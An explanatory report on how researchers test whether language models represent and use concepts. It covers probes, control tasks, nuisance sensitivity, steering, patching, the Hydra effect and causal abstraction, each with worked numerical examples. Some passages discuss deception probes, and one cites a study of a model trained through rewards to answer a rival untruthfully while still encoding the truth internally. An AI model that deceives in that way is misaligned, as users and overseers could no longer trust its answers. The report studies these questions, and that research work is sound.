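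Probe accuracy would not show that the days lie on a circle. Monday scores 1 on the first coordinate and no other day scores above 0.62, so a linear probe can pick out Monday perfectly, and six more probes can do the same for the other days. A model that has the circle may also be unable to use it. GPT-2 has one, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly.

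Activations that lie on a circle also don't necessarily represent something continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle of days represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days about as far. In ordinary text the activations formed seven clusters with little between them, so the model seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle.

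### When the probe does the work

Probes with several layers can decode more than linear ones, but they can also memorize more from their training examples. If a probe learns from those examples that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, it needs only the identity of each word from the network. High accuracy would then show only that the probe had memorized each word's part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence, and trained a second probe of the same type to predict these random labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and measured it on ELMo, a language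 model from 2018:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the meaningless one. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Its lead in accuracy may have come from the probe identifying words more easily there.

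Researchers still use control tasks. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to track how decodable 12 concepts were at 19 points in a model's training. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that a representation encodes the target property. A probe that detects compliance with instructions can predict truth labels well when the two coincide and will do badly on random labels, so it will have high selectivity even though it doesn't detect truth.

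Researchers can design a control to rule out a particular alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would let the model solve the task. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they were detecting more than position.

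### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea behind control tasks. They argued that if probing is meant to measure how much information a representation R contains about a property z, one should use the best probe available. That information is the quantity in Yetman's first condition, I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R). A probe's prediction errors give an upper limit on H(z|R), the uncertainty about z that remains once R is known, and a better probe brings that limit closer to the true value. They also argued that a probe should not be marked down for memorizing, because knowing a language consists partly of having memorized its words.

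This definition has an awkward consequence. A network computes R from the input sentence S, and processing can lose information about z but never add any:

I(S, z) ≥ I(R, z)

Suppose no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is very likely when the activations are long lists of precise numbers. Then a sufficiently powerful function could recover the sentence S from its activations R and work out the grammatical property z from the sentence. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about z as the sentence does, or I(R, z) = I(S, z). A perfect probe would measure a fact about language, and its success would not be evidence of anything the network had done.

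Real probes can miss information that the vectors contain. Pimentel and colleagues compared probes on BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, and fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The BERT probe reduced it to 0.23 bits and the fastText probe to 0.39. But in Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe only 0.23. In principle, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, since the word can be identified from them. The BERT probe did worse in Turkish because the right function was hard to learn from limited data.

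Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, though they did not define ease of extraction. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) took up the suggestion in *Conditional probing*, using encryption as an analogy. An encrypted document has the same information about its topic as the original, but almost nobody can use it without the key. Decrypting the document makes that information usable without adding any, and a network may do something similar with a sentence.

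To measure this, they used a theory of usable information in which one first chooses a family V of permitted functions, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(z|R), is the average prediction error, in bits, of the best function in V. The usable information is:

I_V(R → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z|R)

In the example h = a + 2b, suppose all four values of h are equally common. An unrestricted function can extract the full 1 bit of information about a from h, but a linear probe that outputs probabilities can extract only about 0.15 bits. Both can extract the full 1 bit about b. A layer that converted h into two separate numbers, a and b, would add no information in the ordinary sense, but it would raise the linearly usable information about a from 0.15 bits to 1 bit.

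Hewitt and colleagues' theory answers the objection, but every result then depends on V, the family of functions a probe may use. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. Linear functions are a natural choice if the next layer reads the property by a weighted sum. They were a poor choice for the onion code, which the recurrent network easily decoded using a method outside both the linear and ordinary multi-layer probe families.

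### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Restricting the probe to linear functions does not determine which of several correlated properties it measures. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with two made-up scores. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticizes it. Let N be the same for the food. T is the target and N is the nuisance. Compare a score equal to T with a score equal to T + 0.5N:

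| Service | Food | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (T = 0) | Bad (N = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Bad (T = 0) | Good (N = 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good (T = 1) | Bad (N = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Good (T = 1) | Good (N = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |

Every review with good service scores higher than every review with bad service in both columns. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.75 classifies every review correctly with either, so no test of accuracy on these reviews can distinguish the two scores. But if someone rewrites a review to change the food from bad to good and keeps the service the same, T does not change and T + 0.5N rises by 0.5.

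Klein measured this effect in real probes. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. For the score T + 0.5N, the change is 0.5 and the gap is 1, so the sensitivity is 0.5. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target.

The study used four target-nuisance pairs and two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair, Klein trained 70 linear probes that differed in layer and fitting method. In the main experiments, the nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of the training examples. People had already written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. That model and a Qwen model judged each edit, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted, which ranged from 41% of the restaurant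 edits to 93% of the biography edits. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which barely changed the scores.

These are the ranges of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, meaning within 0.01 of it:

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service in restaurant reviews | Food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
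| Surgeon or nurse in biographies | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product reviews | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product reviews | First-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

The best service probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966. But for some of the best probes, changing only what a review said about the food moved the score 83% of the way to the other service class. On reviews where service and food disagreed, probes within 0.01 of the best had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69, so some did worse than guessing. Choosing a more accurate probe did not reliably reduce sensitivity to irrelevant content, because the rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings.

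The product reviews have two nuisances. Negation words like "not" are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person words are equally common in both. But when Klein built the same 90% agreement into the training data for both, the probes became more sensitive to first-person words than to negation. They had picked up a correlation that existed only in their training sample.

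### What better training data repaired

Klein also trained probes on decorrelated data, in which the nuisance agreed with the target only half the time. This removed most of the systematic effect. For the biographies and both sets of product reviews, the average nuisance sensitivity of the most accurate probes fell to within 0.08 of zero.

The restaurant probes improved less. On Qwen, the most accurate ones still had sensitivities between 0.02 and 0.28. These are averages, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out, and individual reviews still typically moved by 0.25 of the gap between classes. This is partly because the directions for food and service overlap inside the models. Their cosine was between 0.65 and 0.83, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A probe that points along the service direction will therefore respond somewhat to praise for the food,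 even if its training data are perfectly balanced.

If balanced data aren't available, researchers can remove the nuisance's direction from the activations before training the probe. They can also choose among probes by their performance on examples where target and nuisance disagree. Using both methods on the correlated data lowered the sensitivity of the chosen service probe on Qwen from 0.69 to 0.34, while its AUROC fell by only 0.007. Both methods require someone to have thought of and labeled the nuisance.

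The exact figures depend on how well the edits isolate the nuisance. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits, and one rated 12% of them wrong and the other 22%, for instance because the edit changed the strength of the opinion. The restaurant figures also change with the filter, though the order of the probes by sensitivity stays much the same. The central result depends only on large differences among equally accurate probes, which Klein found in three of the four settings.

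### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with questionnaires. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as openness to experience. Construct validity concerns whether a test score really measures the construct it is named after. In the classic account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955, evidence for it takes two forms:

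- **Convergent validity.** Different measures of the same construct should agree with one another.
- **Discriminant validity.** Measures of one construct should agree with each other more than they agree with measures of a different construct.

Klein applies a stricter form of the discriminant test, in which the score must not depend on the nuisance variable when the target is held fixed. The earliest air thermometers would have failed this test because they were open to the atmosphere, so their readings changed with air pressure as well as temperature.

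The most accurate service probes passed a convergent test, because their scores moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between the classes when an edit changed what a review said about the service. The same probes had sensitivities to food as high as 0.89, so a probe can respond fully to its target and almost as strongly to something else. The deception probes whose scores were unrelated across types of deception have the opposite problem, since they fail to converge as measures of a single construct should. Applying the psychologists' terms to these probes is this report's own interpretation.

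A probe that passes both tests may still depend on a nuisance variable that nobody has identified. Klein therefore regards discriminant evidence as necessary but not sufficient for calling a score a measure of a concept.

### What decodability supports

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should name a model, a layer, a concept and a set of data. They count the concept as linearly represented if a weighted sum of that layer's activations, plus a constant, predicts it on that data with an average error below a stated limit. The choice of data matters as much as the choice of model. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test by adding and subtracting vectors, but under 30% in a larger test.

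High held-out accuracy shows that the layer carries information about the labels, and that a single weighted sum of its activations can extract this information for inputs like those in the test. That is enough for some purposes, such as sorting more reviews from the same source. Later layers could also use this information, although they may not.

A probe's accuracy does not show exactly what its direction represents. An AUROC of 0.966 for service could come from a score that tracks service alone or one that tracks a mixture of service and food. Similarly, the nearly one hundred directions that sorted honest arguments from deceptive ones could all be accurate while combining deception with different amounts of tone, topic or compliance. Only testing them on examples that separate these properties would show whether they do.

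## Interventions: testing whether the network uses the concept

A probe may compute information that the network doesn't. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a network that plays Othello. If the network's activations stored only the list of moves so far, a powerful probe could still work out which squares hold black or white pieces. To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the network's moves change to match.

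### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its inputs:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

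Harding takes these from widely shared views in the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

A successful probe is enough to establish Information. Use is harder to establish. If the vector carried less information about the property but otherwise stayed the same, the network should do its task worse. A probe can't test this because it doesn't change the vector. Reading the weights isn't enough either, because we can't see directly from them how the network handles parts of speech or truth.

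Harding includes Misrepresentation so that representations can explain a model's failures. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation works only if BERT's state can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

Yetman argues that representation does not require the possibility of error, because a representation's accuracy does not by itself explain success or failure. A map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly will serve a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, so requiring that error be possible would wrongly exclude it. Yetman's account still allows inaccurate representations, so the disagreement is only about whether the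 possibility of error is a necessary condition. Error matters more for deciding what a state represents, which is a separate problem from whether the network uses the state.

### Erasing a direction

The simplest way to test for use is to delete the part of the activation vector that lies along the probe's direction d:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

In the toy network, d was (0.6, 0.8, 0), the honest vector was (1, 2, 5) and the deceptive one was (4, 6, 5). Erasing d turns both into (−0.32, 0.24, 5), so later layers can no longer use this vector to distinguish the two cases.

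But the erased vector isn't neutral. Its score is 0, well below the threshold of 4.7, so the probe gives a probability of deception of only 0.009. The probe now assigns a higher probability to honesty than it assigned to deception before the erasure. Harding requires an erasure to make probes less certain, which here would mean setting the score to 4.7. The vector would then be (2.5, 4, 5) and the probability 0.5.

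Harding also requires this of every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the property, since nobody knows in advance how those layers read it. Erasing just one of the nearly one hundred directions that Boxo and colleagues found would not meet this requirement.

If erasing d makes the network worse at the task, and erasing a random direction of the same size doesn't, the network probably depends on something along d. If nothing changes, the network doesn't need d for that task, but it may still use the same information from another direction, layer or word position.

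### Replacing a direction with its value from another input

An interchange intervention, also called patching, copies part of the network's state from one input to another. To patch only the direction d, the experimenter runs the network on a source input and moves the original vector until its score matches the source's:

h′ = h + (d·h_source − d·h)d

Suppose the source vector is (4, 6, 9), with a score of 7.2, and the original is the honest vector (1, 2, 5), with a score of 2.2. The scores differ by 5, so the patched vector is (1, 2, 5) + 5d = (4, 6, 5). The third number stays at 5, whereas copying the whole source vector would have changed it to 9.

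Patching avoids arbitrary values like the 0 above, because the new score is one the network produced. If the answer turns deceptive, the difference along d was enough to change it in this context. If the answer stays honest, that difference was not enough on its own, though it might still contribute together with other parts of the state.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αd. With α = 50, the toy network's honest vector becomes (31, 42, 5), which scores 52.2, far beyond anything the network produces by itself. A change in behavior shows that the direction can influence the output at that strength, but not that the network normally uses the direction to produce that behavior.

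Steering is more convincing when it produces a specific change that we would expect if the network used the concept. Neel Nanda and colleagues added vectors meant to flip one square from "yours" to "mine" to the Othello network's activations. Yetman reports that the network's predicted moves then fitted the altered board. A general disturbance would be unlikely to have that effect.

Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction will change something, so experiments need controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares each steering direction with a random one and with one from a probe trained on shuffled labels, using the same layer, strength and size of push. A direction failed a similar comparison in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), where a probe could detect whether a digit in an arithmetic problem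 had received a carry. Moving the activations from the average for "no carry" to the average for "carry" should have changed that digit of the answer, but it made the model favor the changed answer no more than shifts along three random perpendicular directions did. The paper concludes only that this direction, at one layer and one position, is not enough to control the answer.

Testing a direction both forwards and backwards also helps. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that pushing either way along a direction for correctness had similar effects, so the effects apparently depended on the size of the push rather than its meaning. A direction for refusal did much better. With strong pushes, almost all the answers that the model would otherwise have got wrong began with words of refusal. But only about a third of the full answers ended up as refusals,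 so a test that checked only the first few words would have exaggerated the effect.

A negative result is uninformative if the method wouldn't have worked anywhere. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers planned to steer a model partway through its written reasoning, and checked their method by first trying it at the point where the model gives its answer. The method changed none of 400 answers, so they declared the whole test uninterpretable. In a later exploratory experiment, they swapped in states from elsewhere in the reasoning. This often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

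### Intervention consistency

A successful steering demonstration shows that one way of changing the network's state had the expected effect. Intervention consistency is a stronger condition, which requires every way of setting the concept to a value to have the effects that the concept's theory predicts and to leave other concepts unchanged.

Suppose the toy network's later layers ignore the first number and make the answer deceptive when the second number is above 4, and honest otherwise. Steering from (1, 2, 5) to (4, 6, 5) makes the answer deceptive because it raises the second number to 6. The vector (12, 0, 5) has the same probe score as (4, 6, 5), since 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, but its answer is honest because the second number is 0. Steering therefore works because the probe's direction includes the second number, even though the network doesn't use the probe score itself.

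The network might never produce (12, 0, 5), and no mapping could hold after arbitrary damage to the network, so "every way" should cover a stated range of changes, such as patches from any input in a large and varied set. The theory must also specify the expected effects of these changes. The rules of the game do this exactly for the Othello network, but a researcher studying deception would need something like the everyday generalizations about belief and action. Causal abstraction makes the requirement precise by writing the theory as a simpler causal model.

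The RAVEL benchmark, which Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, measures both parts of the condition. Suppose a model associates Paris with France, Europe and the French language. An experimenter replaces part of the model's state on a prompt about Paris with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo, aiming to change only the country. RAVEL measures how often the model's answer about the country changes as intended, here to Japan, and how often its answers about continent and language stay the same, then averages the two scores.

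Doing nothing scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Copying the model's entire state for Tokyo could score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, if the cities differ in every attribute tested. Both average 50%, so we need to read the two scores separately. Klein cites RAVEL and a 2025 study by Marc Canby and colleagues as evidence that changing the target more completely tends to disturb other information more.

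*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) applied similar requirements to erasure. Its models learned invented words for images that differed in layout, shape and stroke. After the researchers erased layout, a model's accuracy should have fallen to chance (33%) on layout and stayed above 75% on shape and stroke. The paper concludes that the models' representations were not causal in this sense.

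Sometimes an intervention can't isolate a concept because the network conflates it with another. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested whether models could judge if arguments were logically valid. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct recognized 99.6% of valid arguments when their content was plausible, but only 60.5% when it was implausible. Steering the models along a direction for plausibility also shifted their judgments of validity, and steering along a direction for validity shifted their judgments of plausibility. If the experiment had measured only validity judgments, steering along the validity direction would have looked successful. If the overlap is in the model's own representations, choosing the direction more carefully may not remove it, and "validity" may be the wrong word for what the model represents.

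### Decodable concepts that the network barely uses

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a truth probe's direction affected a model's behavior. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers about factual statements, such as those about cities and inventors. The probe's direction as a whole was already known to affect the model's behavior. They divided this direction using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 16,384.

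The researchers ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the dot product of each feature with the probe's direction. The other measured how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then deleted the features that appeared in both rankings, an equal number that only the probe ranked highly, and an equal number of random ones. These are the shares of answers that flipped:

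| Deleted features | Main experiment | Average of five repeats | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both rankings | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Probe only | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The shared features had the largest effect, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The probe-only features are more informative, because deleting them moved the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features, but flipped fewer answers. That difference was modest on held-out statements, so the probe-only features are better described as weakly used than as unused.

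The flipped answers also don't show that these features control whether the model answers honestly. Among 800 statements, deleting 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Under the instruction to answer wrongly, the model had been right 40% of the time, and deleting the features did not improve its accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the deletion removed evidence for "True", which pushed the model towards "False" regardless of the facts.

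In other experiments, the decodable direction had no detectable effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* studied a model that had learned through rewards never to answer a rival truthfully. A linear probe still decoded the true answer perfectly from the model's activations. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations at four strengths, up to 8.6% of the typical length of an activation vector, and got no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of them.

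Such results may occur because training rewards a network for its outputs and doesn't penalize it for carrying information it doesn't use. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) suggests this for models that process speech. Probes could decode a speaker's emotion from certain directions, even for new speakers, but replacing those directions changed at most about 2% more answers. Tone of voice may pass through the model because the parts that process sound preserve it, when the model needs only the words to produce the right text.

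Klein cites *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of logical validity by Smitha Muthya Sudheendra and Jaideep Srivastava, as evidence that a probe's accuracy need not reflect what a model uses. Behavior can also mislead, by making a concept look unused when it isn't. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to nearly every question about some simple relations, yet a probe on its activations separated the questions whose correct answer was "yes" from the others with an AUROC of 1.00.

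Information in the model's activations can affect its output without changing its answer, which could explain why the model seems to ignore that information. The paper splits the model's preference for "yes" into a constant default and a signal that depends on the question. If the default were 5 and the signal were +2 or −2, the total would be 7 or 3. Both are positive, so the model would answer "yes" either way. The signal can be traced to particular parts of a network. In the related model Qwen3-8B, deleting four attention heads (components that move information between word positions) removed about 40% of the signal, while deleting random heads removed at most 3%. Experimenters should therefore measure how strongly a model favors an answer as well as which answer it gives.

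An intervention can also succeed where a decoding method fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. Some steered the model correctly more than 90% of the time, but gave incoherent results when converted directly into word probabilities with the model's output layer. A trained probe, which is another way of decoding a vector, might still have identified the task.

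### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a patch that has exactly the predicted effect can mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed why in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and produces an output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output depends on x only through h₃. The first value, h₁, varies with x but has no connection to the output. The second, h₂, is connected to the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

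We now patch the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂. The original input is 1 and the source input is 5, so their hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their scores along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the original's hidden values, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network's output for the source.

The difference in h₁ between the two inputs has pushed h₂ to a value it never normally takes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network stores x along v and uses it there, although it seems to. If the experimenter copies h₁ and h₂ completely from the source, the hidden values are (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

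This suggests checking the result by removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching only what remains. Here that is h₂, which is 0 for both inputs, so the patch does nothing, showing that the original effect was an illusion. Makelov and colleagues also recommend comparing how much the connected and disconnected parts vary across ordinary inputs.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model that had to choose the right name to complete a sentence. Patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the original answer by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%.

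Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. A result in *Whose Effect Is It?* partly supports them, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state can transfer other information that counteracts the change, so a larger effect from patching only the direction doesn't prove that the direction is an illusion.

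The reply does not solve the problem in the small network, where the pathway through h₂ does not contribute to the normal output. We can still use v to control the output, but to claim that the network represents x along v and uses it there, we must show that the pathway is active without intervention.

### Networks that compensate for damage

Erasure has the opposite weakness, because a network may use a state and still perform well without it. Yetman compares this to a house burned down by a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, but both were causes. Training methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, encourage this redundancy.

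Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer often compensated by changing its output. They called this the Hydra effect and found it even in models trained without dropout.

Suppose component A adds 5 to a model's preference for the right answer and component B adds 1, for a total of 6. When an experimenter deletes A, B increases its contribution to 5, so the total falls by only 1, even though A had contributed 5. If the experimenter deletes A but holds B at its original value of 1, the total falls by 5, which is A's full contribution.

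Yetman's answer to redundancy is that researchers can run the same case again, which nobody can do with a burned house. They can delete A alone, B alone and then both. If performance drops only when both are gone, they have learned something about how the network works. This is practical when they have a good idea of where the backup is. With 20 candidate components, there are more than a million combinations to delete, and a backup that is inactive until another component is deleted may not be among the candidates.

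## Causal abstraction: matching the network to a simpler causal model

Intervention consistency requires a theory that predicts what every intervention on a concept will do. In causal abstraction, that theory is a much smaller model, and the experimenter checks whether the network responds to interventions as the small model does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes such a match as a necessary condition for saying that a system carries out a particular computation.

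Their main example is a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. Someone sees two shapes and two faces and has to judge whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes only if both pairs match or neither does. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do such tasks with some help from symbols. An obvious method is to judge each pair separately and then compare the two judgments. A network that used this method would need an internal state for whether the two shapes are the same.

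### Causal models and the condition for a match

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule, called a mechanism, for computing each variable from others. The obvious method for the equality task can be written as a small circuit:

- A₁ and A₂ are the shapes (1 for a circle, 0 for a square), and A₃ and A₄ are the faces (1 for a smile, 0 for a frown).
- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise. B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄ and 0 otherwise.
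- C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

To run the circuit, we start from the inputs and compute the other values in order. A circle, a square and two smiles give B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value. If we set B₂ to 0 in this case, C becomes 1, even though the faces still match.

A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are the neurons, and its mechanisms are weighted sums followed by simple non-linear functions. Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the circuit (the high-level one). Comparing them takes two translations. The function τ turns a complete state of the network into a state of the circuit, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the circuit. The circuit is an exact transformation of the network if

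τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the circuit. The two routes must lead to the same state. Supplying an input counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary behavior as well.

The simplest way to translate is to group neurons. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the circuit has its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and a separate map turns each group's values into a value of its variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) breaks this down into ignoring some neurons, merging others into groups and merging values whose differences don't matter. The paper illustrates the last step with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck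 at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

### An equality network worked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network whose weights they chose by hand. Its mechanisms use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

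h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second layer combines the results:

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

and the network's answer is "same relation" if y is 0 and "different relation" if y is positive. The paper prints the last two weights as 0.99 without the minus sign, but two unequal pairs would then give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer. The formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of the network has the minus signs.

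To match the network to the circuit, we pair each input with the corresponding A and the output with C. We assign the group h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and B₁ is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal. We assign h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. The second layer is not in any group.

For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), which stands for a circle, a square and two smiles, the first layer is (1, 0, 0, 0). This translates to B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. The second layer is (1, 0, 1, 0), so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is "different relation". The circuit also gives C = 0.

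For an interchange intervention, we need a source input on which the faces differ, such as (1, 1, 0, 1). On this input, h₃ is 0 and h₄ is 1. Copying these two values into the original run changes its first layer to (1, 0, 0, 1). The second layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), so the sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98 and y is 0, which changes the answer to "same relation". In the circuit, the corresponding intervention sets B₂ to 0 while B₁ stays at 0, so C changes to 1, which matches the network's new answer.

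We don't have to test every pair of inputs in this way. Let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and the output depends only on them:

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

| Shapes | Faces | a | b | y | Circuit's C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

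An interchange intervention can only move the network from one row of this table to another, so the circuit predicts all of them correctly.

The match fails for some values that an experimenter could choose. For example, no input makes h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1. If we force them to 1 while the faces match, the map treats them as equal, so the circuit predicts C = 1. But y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network answers "different relation". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid such cases by leaving the map undefined for values that no input produces.

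Nothing in the arithmetic so far is about faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and the output already have content, and suggest that the states in between get their content from their causal role. On this view, h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the two faces have the same expression. They carry this information and the network uses it. They can also be wrong, as in the run with the interchange intervention, where the network treats two smiling faces as having different expressions.

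### Re-describing the space before grouping

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

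It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This happens only for the input (1, 1), where the neurons' values are 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88.

Suppose we match x₁ to h₁ and x₂ to h₂. The base input is (0, 1), which gives h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, and the source input is (1, 1). Copying x₁ from the source should make both inputs 1, so the answer should be "true". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so the network answers "false". Matching x₁ to h₂ fails too. No grouping of the neurons works, because each neuron mixes the two inputs.

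The mixing is a rotation by 20 degrees, and we can undo it:

z₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

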